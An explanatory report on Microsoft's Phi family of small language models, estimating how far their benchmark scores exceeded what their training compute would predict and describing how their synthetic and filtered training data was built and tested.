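# Microsoft's Phi models: high benchmark scores from little training compute, and what synthetic data explains

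## What are the Phi models, and what did Microsoft claim for them?

Phi is a family of small language models that Microsoft Research began releasing in June 2023. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and by doing this repeatedly it can answer questions, solve exercises and write computer code. On several standard tests, the Phi models scored about as well as models many times their size, although Microsoft used far less computation to train them. Microsoft attributes the scores to the training data, which it describes as "textbook-quality". Larger models wrote some or most of that data, depending on the version. Critics have doubted the scores, Microsoft's explanation, or both.

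### Parameters, tokens, compute and scaling laws

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Models read and write text in tokens, which are on average a little less than a word long. Training goes through a large body of text token by token, repeatedly adjusting the parameters to make the correct next token a little more likely. Developers often train on the same text several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Eight epochs on a dataset of 7 billion tokens is more than 50 billion tokens of training.

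Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers, or FLOP, used to train a model. For models of the usual design, it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, so even a small model can take a lot of compute if it is trained on enough text. Published figures normally cover only the model's own training run and leave out any compute used beforehand, which matters a good deal for Phi.

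Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Phi-1 became known for its results on HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions from descriptions and the evaluator runs the code to see whether it works. The usual score is the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt. Later Phi reports rely more on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

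Scores on such tests tend to rise with compute, and fairly regularly. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, the paper that introduced phi-1, date the finding to around 2017, when researchers noticed that performance improves somewhat predictably as either the network or the compute grows. The field's name for these regularities is scaling laws. In a common form, a model's prediction error L falls as a power of compute C:

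L ≈ L₀ + a · C^(−b)

Here L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and researchers fit the constants a and b to a series of training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the error above L₀. Benchmark scores follow this curve only loosely. The constants also depend on the data and training method, so a curve fitted on ordinary web text may not accurately predict the error of a model trained on other data. A model that scores well above others trained with similar compute is a capability-per-compute outlier, and the early Phi models are the best-known candidates.

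Most language models train mainly on organic data, which is text that people wrote. Synthetic data is training text that a model generated or rewrote. The model that supplies it is the teacher, and distillation means training another model, the student, on the teacher's output so that it acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The student can be far smaller than the teacher and train on far less text, because the teacher has already selected and organized the material.

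### The series from TinyStories to Phi-4-reasoning

The idea came from an experiment with children's stories. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, who both later co-wrote the phi-1 paper, used a large model to write TinyStories, a dataset of simple tales, and trained very small models on it. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues describe the result as a 10-million-parameter model that can produce coherent English. This work led Gunasekar and colleagues to hypothesize that better data can change the shape of the scaling laws, which they tested on computer code.

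Phi-1, which Microsoft announced in June 2023, has 1.3 billion parameters. Its dataset contained about 7 billion tokens of filtered web material and of textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Training took about four days on eight Nvidia A100 processors. The model solved 50.6% of HumanEval and 55.5% of MBPP, a second set of basic Python problems. Gunasekar and colleagues compared its HumanEval score with those of other models. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of data, scored 33.6%, and Google's PaLM-Coder, with 540 billion parameters, scored 35.9%. Only GPT-4 (67%) and WizardCoder (57.3%, with 16 billion parameters) scored higher than Phi-1 in their table.

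The table compares dataset sizes, and StarCoder's dataset was over 140 times as large as phi-1's. But phi-1 went over its data about eight times, so it processed slightly more than 50 billion tokens. If StarCoder's trillion tokens stand for a single pass, it processed about twenty times as many tokens as phi-1. StarCoder also has about twelve times as many parameters, which widens the gap in training compute by the same factor. Phi-1 was also built for a narrow task, writing short Python functions. *Textbooks Are All You Need* says that this was by design and that a student model can plausibly beat its teacher on such a task. Phi-1 did beat its teacher, GPT-3.5, which scored 47% on HumanEval.

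Later in 2023, Phi-1.5 applied the same approach to common-sense reasoning in ordinary language. It had 1.3 billion parameters, like Phi-1, and its training data added synthetic texts on general subjects but included no general web crawl. Li and colleagues reported that it matched models five times larger on natural-language tasks and outperformed most non-frontier models on grade-school mathematics and basic coding. They also found that it shared the faults of larger models, including inventing facts.

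Microsoft made larger claims for phi-2, released in December 2023 according to The Verge's *Microsoft says its newest compact “small language model,” Phi-2, is bigger* (2023). Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* reports that the model has 2.7 billion parameters, processed 1.4 trillion tokens, and "matches or outperforms models up to 25x larger" on complex benchmarks. The comparison is with Llama-2-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and the team wrote that phi-2 did better in coding and mathematics.

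The averages in the same post support only half of that claim. Phi-2 beat Llama-2-70B in coding, 53.7 to 38.3, but trailed it in mathematics, 61.1 to 64.1. Llama-2-70B also led in the other three groups of tests, though by just 0.4 points in common-sense reasoning. It is still remarkable that phi-2 came within three points in mathematics at a twenty-fifth of the size. Phi-2 compares better with models closer to its own size. It beat Llama-2-13B in all five groups, barely in language understanding but by 61.1 to 34.2 in mathematics. On MBPP, it scored 59.1, against 27.2 for Google's Gemini Nano 2, which has 3.2 billion parameters.

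In April 2024, Microsoft turned the research line into a product with Phi-3, which it offered to customers of its cloud service, Azure. Phi-3 came in three sizes. The first to appear, Phi-3 Mini, had 3.8 billion parameters, according to The Verge's *Microsoft launches Phi-3, its smallest AI model yet*. The largest had 14 billion, and it is a useful baseline for phi-4, released in December 2024, which has the same number of parameters and nearly the same architecture. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) reported that phi-4 scored 80.4 on MATH, up from 44.6 for the largest Phi-3, and 56.1 on GPQA, up from 31.2. They attribute the gains to better data, a better training schedule and new methods in post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model that already predicts text to follow instructions. Phi-4 processed about 10 trillion tokens in training, and synthetic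 data made up the bulk of its training material.

The Phi-4 Technical Report claims that phi-4 goes beyond distillation. According to the report, earlier Phi models largely distilled the abilities of GPT-4, whereas phi-4 scored higher than its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA (56.1 against 50.6) and MATH (80.4 against 74.6). The report also puts phi-4 level with or above Llama-3.1-405B, a model 29 times its size, on many reasoning benchmarks. Compared with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, a model of the same size, phi-4 had a small lead on MATH, where Qwen scored 75.6, and a larger one on GPQA, where Qwen scored 42.9. Phi-4 did badly on some other tests in the report. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 3.0, below Qwen (5.4), phi-3 (7.6) and GPT-4o (39.4). On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it scored 63.0 against Qwen's 78.7.

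Microsoft's *Empowering innovation* (2025) introduced Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal in February. They have 3.8 and 5.6 billion parameters, according to Kowatek's *Microsoft’s new Phi-4 AI models pack big performance in small packages*. Phi-4-multimodal also takes images and speech. Three reasoning models followed at the end of April. These write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute per answer. Phi-4-reasoning is phi-4 trained further on worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini. Phi-4-reasoning-plus adds reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and it writes about one and a half times as many tokens per answer as Phi-4-reasoning. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, with 3.8 billion parameters, was trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

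Microsoft's claim about the two larger models changed within ten weeks. Microsoft's *One year of Phi* (2025), published on 30 April, says they do better than the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on AIME 2025, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. Microsoft Research's *Phi-Reasoning* (2025), published in July, says they are only comparable to it. The July article also gives a reason to be cautious about any such ranking, because scores varied widely between runs. Across 50 runs of the same exam, o3-mini's accuracy ranged from 70% to 100%, and that of a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 30% to 70%. Comparing parameter counts also makes Phi look somewhat more efficient than it is, since DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token.

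The table lists the main releases.

| Release | Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Microsoft's headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | TinyStories (precursor) | 10 million | – | Coherent English from a tiny model |
| June 2023 | phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 7 billion in the dataset, just over 50 billion processed | 50.6% on HumanEval |
| 2023 | phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | – | Level with models 5 times larger on natural-language tasks |
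| December 2023 | phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | Level with or above models up to 25 times larger on complex benchmarks |
| April 2024 | phi-3 | 3.8 billion (Mini) to 14 billion | – | 77.9 on MMLU (14-billion version) |
| December 2024 | phi-4 | 14 billion | About 10 trillion | 80.4 on MATH and 56.1 on GPQA, above its teacher |
| February 2025 | Phi-4-mini, Phi-4-multimodal | 3.8 billion, 5.6 billion | – | Ahead of rivals of similar size |
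| April 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | – | Above OpenAI's o1-mini on most benchmarks |
| April 2025 | Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8 billion | – | Comparable to o1-mini in mathematics |
| By July 2025 | Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | – | – | Responses 10 times faster |
| March 2026 | Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 15 billion | About 200 billion, with images | 17 percent above Google's Gemma 3 12B on a visual mathematics test |

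### Where the series stands

Microsoft now rarely releases new Phi models. Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, available by the end of July 2025, was a faster variant for phones and laptops; the speed figure in the table comes from Windows Central's *Microsoft's new 'flash' reasoning AI model ships with a hybrid architecture*. Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, released in March 2026, combines Phi-4-reasoning with an existing image-reading model, as described in Techzine's *Microsoft introduces open-source multimodal Phi-4 reasoning model*. It was trained on roughly 200 billion tokens, a fifth of what rivals used according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft built Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B to know when to think*. This extends the earlier Phi argument, that a model can score well with little training, to models that read images, but the figure excludes the text already used to train phi-4. Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B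 appears to be the latest Phi model, and Microsoft has not announced a Phi-5.

Microsoft is replacing Phi in its own products with a smaller model, Aion Instruct. In June 2026 Microsoft previewed Aion-1.0-Instruct in its Edge browser, which had used Phi-4-mini for a year, and explained that Phi-4-mini's hardware requirements had kept it off many devices (Microsoft, 2026). By late November Aion had replaced Phi-4-mini in Edge (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*). Windows is due to move from Phi Silica, its built-in 3.8-billion-parameter version of Phi, to Aion Instruct, which has 2.3 billion parameters and accepts about nine times as much input (Al-Joundi, 2026, *Microsoft Aion Instruct*). Microsoft planned to bring Aion to ordinary PCs in January 2027. Al-Joundi promised a technical report on Aion, and until one appears outsiders cannot tell how much of the Phi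 recipe went into it.

Azure still offered Microsoft's *Phi open model family* in August 2026, but the company's research effort now runs under other names, including Fara1.5, a set of small models that operate a web browser. The MAI models, which Microsoft launched in June 2026, are a bigger change. According to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft trained all seven without distillation from any outside laboratory, whereas the Phi models had depended on outside laboratories' models as teachers from the start.

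### The claim and three doubts about it

"Textbooks Are All You Need", the phi-1 paper, described the power of high-quality data "in breaking existing scaling laws". The phi-2 team used almost the same phrase, promising "insights for breaking the conventional language model scaling laws". The phi-4 report made a weaker claim, that improvements in data quality "can rival, and sometimes surpass" the gains that usually come from more compute.

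"Breaking" scaling laws can mean two things. On the modest reading, better data gives a model more ability for the same compute, and the model still improves as compute grows. This contradicts no scaling law, because each law holds for a given kind of data. On the bold reading, good enough data makes scale largely unnecessary. Microsoft's own results support the modest reading. Phi-1-small, a 350-million-parameter version from the same pipeline, scored 45% on HumanEval, below the larger phi-1, and Gunasekar and colleagues concluded that the number of parameters plays a key role in the abilities that emerge. Between phi-1 and phi-4 the team raised the parameters elevenfold and the tokens processed about 200-fold, which suggests that it still needed scale.

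The modest reading would still matter a great deal to anyone who estimates a model's abilities from its training compute, or the reverse. Whether it is true depends on how three doubts are resolved.

One is contamination, the presence of test questions or close paraphrases of them in the training data. A model trained on such data can score well by recalling answers. Microsoft Research conceded in the phi-2 post that many public benchmarks might leak into training data, and the phi-1 and phi-4 reports describe checks for contamination.

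The models may also do worse in ordinary use than on benchmarks. Phi-4's results suggest this, with top scores in competition mathematics but poor ones on simple factual questions and following instructions. Users have complained of similar weaknesses, which a benchmark average can hide.

The last doubt is that phi-1's training compute, eight processors running for about four days, excludes the compute that its teacher, GPT-3.5, used to write the textbooks and exercises. It also excludes the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5, which has 175 billion parameters according to Gunasekar and colleagues' table. If much of phi-1's skill came from GPT-3.5, the small figure for its own training run leaves out most of the compute that produced that skill.

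## How far did the scores exceed what the training compute would predict?

Measuring the gap requires an estimate of each Phi model's training compute and a comparison model of known compute with similar scores. The choice of comparison model matters more than any likely error in the estimate. Compared with large models that had similar scores, phi-1 in 2023 used roughly 140 to 240 times less compute, and phi-4 in late 2024 used about 7 times less. Compared with a good model of its own size, phi-4 scored about five points higher on a typical test and lower on a few.

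### Phi's own training compute

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed, repeated passes included. The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice that, which adds 4.

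For phi-1, N is 1.3 billion and D is slightly over 50 billion, so C is about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Gunasekar and colleagues kept the model as it stood after 24,000 training steps, each on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which comes to 50.3 billion tokens. Their eight A100s could have done at most about 9 × 10²⁰ operations in four days, since each can do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ a second in the 16-bit arithmetic they used. The estimate is about 45% of that maximum, which is plausible because processors spend part of their time waiting for data. The team ran the training to 36,000 steps before going back to the earlier version, and including the discarded steps brings the total to about 6 × 10²⁰. The final stage, seven hours of training on Python exercises, adds less than a tenth.

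The same calculation for phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, gives 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Microsoft Research trained it on 96 A100s for 14 days, which at peak speed would allow 3.6 × 10²². Counting only phi-2's own run slightly understates the compute, because the team started from phi-1.5 and transferred its knowledge into the larger model. For phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of open-weight models last updated in February 2026, lists 4.8 trillion tokens, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Phi-4 has the same number of parameters and processed about 10 trillion tokens, for 8.4 × 10²³.

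Phi-4 took about 2,000 times as much training compute as phi-1, which came out 18 months earlier. Most of the increase came from processing more tokens rather than from using a larger model. Phi-1 processed 38 tokens per parameter during training, phi-2 about 520 and phi-4 about 710. StarCoder processed about 65.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used to train AI models, estimates it either from the model and its data or from the hardware and the length of the run. According to its *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, most of the open-weight models in its set took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Phi-3-medium and phi-4 both fall in that range, so their training compute was typical of the open-weight models in that set. Phi-1 used about 1/250 of the set's minimum of 10²³ FLOP.

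Microsoft's latest claim of low training compute is for Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B. Its 200 billion training tokens at 15 billion parameters come to about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, but the model builds on phi-4, whose text training had already used more than 40 times that.

None of these figures includes generation compute, the FLOP that teacher models spent writing the synthetic text.

### Phi-1 and phi-2 against the models of 2023

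StarCoder's 15.5 billion parameters and trillion training tokens imply 9.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, about 240 times phi-1's figure, yet phi-1 scored 17 points higher on HumanEval. However, phi-1's last training stage consisted of short Python exercises in the same format as HumanEval's problems, and StarCoder had no such stage. WizardCoder, a version of StarCoder further trained on instructions, outscored phi-1 on HumanEval but trailed it on MBPP, 51.8% to 55.5%. The fair reading is that phi-1 roughly matched a finetuned StarCoder with about 1/240 of the compute.

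Phi-1-base, the model before finetuning on exercises, can be compared with other models that had no finetuning. It scored 29% on HumanEval. CodeGen-Mono-16.1B, an earlier model that also specialises in Python, scored 29.3%. Gunasekar and colleagues list 577 billion training tokens for it, which works out at about 140 times phi-1-base's compute. The ratio is much smaller for Replit-Finetuned, which has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 525 billion tokens. It scored 30.5% with about 22 times phi-1-base's compute. Gunasekar and colleagues say that Replit's model took 100 times as many training tokens as phi-1. That is roughly right for dataset size, for which their table gives a factor of 75, but the factor for tokens actually processed is about ten because phi-1 went over its data eight times.

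SantaCoder, the closest of these models in size to phi-1-base, has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 236 billion tokens. It used about four times as much compute as phi-1-base and scored 14.0%, about half phi-1-base's score. Phi-1's advantage over the code models of its day is therefore large in every comparison, though the compute ratio ranges from 4 to 240 depending on the model chosen.

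Phi-2's total training compute is harder to judge against other models', because Microsoft Research compared phi-2 with Llama-2 and Mistral 7B by size and gave no token counts for them. Compute per token can still be compared, since it depends only on the number of parameters. Llama-2-70B uses 26 times as much per token as phi-2, and Mistral 7B uses 2.6 times as much.

Meta released Llama-2 in three sizes, and this makes it possible to ask how large a Llama-2 would have to be to match phi-2. Interpolating between the published scores, on a logarithmic scale of size, gives a different answer for each group of tests:

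- about 13 billion parameters for language understanding
- about 36 billion for BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks
- about 60 billion for common sense and for mathematics
- more than 70 billion for coding

Phi-2's scores were equivalent to those of a Llama-2 model between 5 and more than 26 times its size, depending on the test. The ratio was lowest for language understanding, a group of tests that includes MMLU and reading comprehension.

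By the same comparison, Mistral 7B matches a Llama-2 three to four times its size (22 to 30 billion parameters) in every group except coding, where it too beats the 70-billion version. Other recent small models therefore shared a good part of phi-2's lead over Llama-2, and Mistral 7B did so although its developer did not advertise textbook data. Phi-2 was clearly ahead of Mistral 7B in mathematics (61.1 to 46.4) and coding (53.7 to 39.4), about two points ahead on BBH and common sense, and slightly behind in language understanding.

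### Phi-4 and a narrower gap

The natural large model to compare with phi-4 is Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in the same month. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives 15 trillion training tokens for Llama-3. If Llama 3.3 processed about as many, its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7.5 times phi-4's figure. Most of that difference comes from model size, since Llama 3.3 has five times as many parameters but would have processed only 1.5 times as many tokens.

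Abdin and colleagues compare phi-4 with Llama 3.3 on 13 tests, and phi-4 leads on six. It leads on GPQA (56.1 to 49.1), MATH (80.4 to 66.3) and MMLU-Pro (70.4 to 64.4), a harder version of MMLU. Its other three leads are on two coding tests, HumanEval and the stricter HumanEval+, and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. The HumanEval lead depends on the scoring. Microsoft's evaluation software requires a strict answer format that Llama models have trouble following, and Meta reports 88 for Llama 3.3 on HumanEval, above phi-4's 82.6. Meta also reports a higher MATH score for Llama 3.3, 77, but phi-4 still leads there. Phi-4 is well behind Llama 3.3 on following instructions (by 26 points), factual recall (by 18 points) and DROP (75.5 to 90.2), a reading comprehension test that involves counting and arithmetic.

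Qwen 2.5 14B has the same number of parameters as phi-4, so the ratio of their training compute equals the ratio of their token counts. For phi-4 to have used a tenth of Qwen's compute, Qwen would have had to train on 100 trillion tokens, almost seven times as many as Llama-3. A ratio of one to three is far more likely. Phi-4 beats Qwen on 10 of the 13 tests. The median difference is 4.8 points in phi-4's favour, and the largest is 13.2 points, on GPQA. Phi-3-medium had already lost its lead among models of this size. In the same table, it trails Qwen 2.5 14B on every test except SimpleQA, including by 31 points on MATH.

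The compute figures and ratios in the table are calculated from parameter and token counts. For rivals without a token count, the ratio compares compute per token and is marked "per token".

| Phi model | Training compute (FLOP) | Rival | Rival's compute, as a multiple of Phi's | Scores, Phi and rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | StarCoder, 15.5 billion parameters | 240 | HumanEval: 50.6, 33.6 |
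| phi-1-base | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | CodeGen-Mono, 16.1 billion | 140 | HumanEval: 29, 29.3 |
| phi-1-base | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | Replit-Finetuned, 2.7 billion | 22 | HumanEval: 29, 30.5 |
| phi-1-base | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | SantaCoder, 1.1 billion | 4 | HumanEval: 29, 14.0 |
| phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | Llama-2-70B | 26 per token | Mathematics: 61.1, 64.1 |
| phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | Mistral 7B | 2.6 per token | BBH: 59.2, 57.2 |
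| phi-3-medium | 4.0 × 10²³ | Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 per token | MATH: 44.6, 75.6 |
| phi-4 | 8.4 × 10²³ | Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | MMLU: 84.8, 86.3 |
| phi-4 | 8.4 × 10²³ | Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 per token | MATH: 80.4, 75.6 |

Much larger rivals used over 100 times as much training compute as phi-1, 26 times as much per token as phi-2, and 7.5 times as much as phi-4, though phi-1's rivals were specialised code models and the others were general models. Phi's lead over models of about the same size also shrank, from double the HumanEval score to around five points. Both gaps probably narrowed because Phi's developers got more and more of the score by training on more tokens, while their rivals put more effort into data and small models.

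Estimation error could also more easily explain the smaller gap. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, records labeled "Confident" are accurate to within a factor of 3 and those labeled "Likely" to within a factor of 10. If the estimates for both models were off by a factor of 3 in opposite directions, the combined error would be a factor of 9, which could account for a gap of 7.5 but not one of 240. Such an error is unlikely for phi-4 because its parameter and token counts are published, but someone who had to guess them could not confidently call phi-4 an outlier.

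Phi-3-medium and phi-4 can also be compared with each other, since they have nearly the same architecture and phi-4 took about twice the compute to train. Before post-training, phi-4 was 8.9 points ahead on MATH, 10.3 on MMLU-Pro and 3.0 on MMLU, and 0.7 points behind on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. After post-training, its lead on MATH was 35.8 points. The tests before and after post-training used different prompts, so their results are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of phi-4's strength in mathematics came after pretraining on 10 trillion tokens. The 6ND estimate leaves out post-training, which usually takes little compute.

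### Measures from outside Microsoft

All the comparisons so far rest on rivals that someone had to pick. Xiao and colleagues, a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the company ModelBest, avoid this by measuring every model against one family of reference models. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂ / N

where N is its actual number of parameters and N̂ its effective size, the number a reference model would need to get the same score. To find N̂, they trained small reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula for how the error L on the test answers falls with size and tokens:

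L = a · N^(−α) + b · D^(−β)

They then used larger, fully trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts the error into a benchmark score. Using both curves in reverse converts a score into an error, and that error into the size of a reference model trained on one trillion tokens.

Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models, which have had no instruction training, including Phi models. They tested on MMLU, BBH, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density on the market doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they call the densing law. The published edition covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

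StarCoder has twelve times as many parameters as phi-1, which is about 3.6 doublings, so the trend puts phi-1 about a year ahead. That probably overstates phi-1's lead, because the trend follows the densest model at each date and StarCoder may not have been the densest of its day.

Density is a flawed measure of how well Phi used its compute because the reference model always gets one trillion tokens. A model that processed ten trillion, as phi-4 did, benefits from the other nine, but density doesn't account for the compute they required. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better data, citing the increase from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama-1 to 15 trillion for Llama-3. Some of the apparent progress per parameter therefore comes from more compute per parameter. They also warn that some developers have tuned their models too closely to the benchmarks, in part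 through synthetic data. Any resulting inflation in scores also raises N̂.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that the densing law holds only for skills such as reasoning, which can fit into fewer parameters as training improves, and not for arbitrary facts, such as the year a minor museum opened, because each fact needs its own space. Li put 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity to 201 models and fitted the scores of 93 open models to their size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points, and the release date made almost no difference.

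Phi is unexceptional on this measure. Phi-4 answered 43.2% of questions correctly, the score that Li's fit predicts for a model with 16 billion parameters, about its actual size. Phi-3 Mini answered 28.9%, which corresponds to about half its size. These estimates are rough, with a 90% interval that spans a factor of about 3 in each direction, so Phi-3 Mini's shortfall may be noise. Li's paper is a single-author preprint, and Li revised the scoring after outside readers found that it did not match the method described in the text. Still, phi-4's result of 1.1 times its actual size is too low to fit an advantage of 5 or 10 times in stored facts.

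Li also used developers' published figures to measure how fast scores rise among models of a given size. GPQA scores rose by about 2 points a month, MMLU-Pro by 0.8 and MMLU by 0.6, while SimpleQA barely changed. Over the roughly eight months between phi-3-medium and phi-4, these trends predict gains of about 16 points on GPQA and 7 on MMLU-Pro. Phi-4 gained 25 and 19, which is faster than the field even allowing for twice the compute. This is the best evidence from outside Microsoft's own comparisons that phi-4 was an outlier in reasoning tests at its size, but it relies on scores that Microsoft reported, and Li's GPQA trend is based on only 30 models.

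### Phi beside the small models of 2025 and 2026

Phi-4 scored 13 points higher than Qwen 2.5 14B on GPQA. At 2 points a month, Li's trend would close that gap in less than seven months, so a typical 14-billion-parameter model from the second half of 2025 should have caught up with phi-4. This is an extrapolation, and gains must slow as scores near 100, but phi-4's 56.1 was far from that limit.

Li's test allows a direct comparison between phi-4 and newer models, though only for factual recall. Phi-4 scored 43.2%, Qwen3-14B (2025) scored 43.6%, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b scored 43.5%, and Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 40.0%. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 (2026) scored 44.1% with about a third fewer parameters than phi-4. These differences are too small to rank the models, but phi-4 falls in the middle of the group. Li finds that recall at a given size barely changes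 over time, so an older model should compare best with newer ones on this ability.

General ability has moved much further. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that runs on a MacBook Pro, using a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best score rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months. Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model from Google that fits in 14 gigabytes when compressed, scored 31. The comparison holds memory fixed instead of training compute, and a mixture-of-experts model has more parameters for the same compute per token, so the scores do not show how much training compute the newer models needed. They do show that phi-4, released in December 2024, is a poor guide to what a small model can do in 2026.

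## How was the training data made, and what did Microsoft's own experiments show?

To make Phi's training data, Microsoft used larger models to rate human-written text, so that it could keep the most instructive part, and to write new text such as textbooks, exercises and worked answers. In Microsoft's experiments, this data raised scores in coding and reasoning but lowered them in factual recall. Some kinds of data helped much more than others. Phi-1's textbooks added about two points on HumanEval, while a much smaller set of exercises added more than twenty.

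### Phi-1's filter, textbooks and exercises

Gunasekar and colleagues started with public Python code from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed source files, and StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The two sources contained more than 35 million files and 35 billion tokens. The team inspected random samples and found that many would not teach a beginner much. Some files made no sense without other files, some only set constants or laid out buttons, and some had logic that was hard to follow because it was inside long, poorly documented functions.

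To find the instructive files, the team had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 of them for "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". Rating every file would have taken 350 times as many requests, so the team trained a classifier to predict GPT-4's ratings. An existing code model summarised each file's content as a list of numbers, which the classifier used as input. The classifier kept about 6 billion tokens, roughly one in six. In the team's published examples, it accepted a file of short, commented functions for measuring distances between vectors and rejected the start of a text-editor plug-in that only sets initial values for a long list of variables.

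GPT-3.5 (version gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, according to Microsoft's page for phi-1) then wrote the synthetic part. The main difficulty was getting varied output, because a model given the same prompt many times tends to return the same concepts and solutions with small changes. Eldan and Li had solved this problem in TinyStories by putting random words into each prompt and requiring the story to use them. For phi-1, the team varied the textbooks' topics and intended audiences and constrained the function names in the exercises.

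The synthetic data consisted of just under 1 billion tokens of textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises. One textbook passage defines a singular matrix and then gives a short function that tests for one. The roughly 880,000 exercises average about 200 tokens each. Each gives a function's name and description followed by the code, the same format as HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues considered the data high quality even though they noticed that GPT-3.5's output had a high error rate. They expected GPT-4 to do better.

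The team measured the effect of each step, mostly on a model with 350 million parameters.

| Parameters | Training data | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Unfiltered code, about 200 billion tokens processed | 12.2% |
| 350 million | Filtered code, about 75 billion tokens processed | 17.7% |
| 350 million | Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% |
| 350 million | The same, then exercises (phi-1-small) | 45% |
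| 1.3 billion | Filtered code and textbooks (phi-1-base) | 29% |
| 1.3 billion | The same, then exercises (phi-1) | 50.6% |

The filtering experiment is the clearest evidence that better data can replace compute. A model of the same size scored 5.5 points higher when trained on filtered rather than unfiltered code, with little more than a third of the tokens. The unfiltered run had stopped improving, so more training on the same code would not have closed the gap. The textbooks added another 2.4 points, or four of HumanEval's 164 problems. The exercises added about 25 points to the small model and 21.6 to phi-1, although they make up less than 3% of the dataset.

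Gunasekar and colleagues argue that the exercises did more than teach the test's format. After this last stage of training, phi-1 was better at using Pygame and Tkinter, two Python libraries that do not appear in the exercises, and at answering questions in conversation, though none of the exercises are conversations. They suggest that the exercises made it easier for the model to use what it had learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Their evidence for this is a handful of printed examples. Phi-1 also kept most of its gain when the team removed the exercises that most resembled HumanEval's problems.

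The experiments don't show whether the exercises needed textbook-quality pretraining to work, because the team never used them to finetune a model that had trained on unfiltered code. The nearest comparison is StarCoder, which trained on ordinary code. Finetuning it into WizardCoder raised its HumanEval score by 23.7 points, about as much as the exercises raised phi-1's. This is weak evidence because the two finetuning datasets differ, but it suggests that a model can benefit from good finetuning without special pretraining data.

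### Phi-1.5 and the comparison with web text

For phi-1.5, Li and colleagues added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on science, daily life and how people think. They chose 20,000 topics as starting points and put samples of web text into the prompts for variety. During training, phi-1.5 processed 150 billion tokens, 80% from this new text and 20% from phi-1's data.

They also trained two models with the same design to measure what web text contributes. They trained phi-1.5-web-only on filtered web text and code alone, and phi-1.5-web on a mixture of about 40% web text, 40% new synthetic text and 20% phi-1 data. The table gives the scores in percent.

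| Test | Web only | Mostly synthetic (phi-1.5) | Both (phi-1.5-web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| MMLU | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | below 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |

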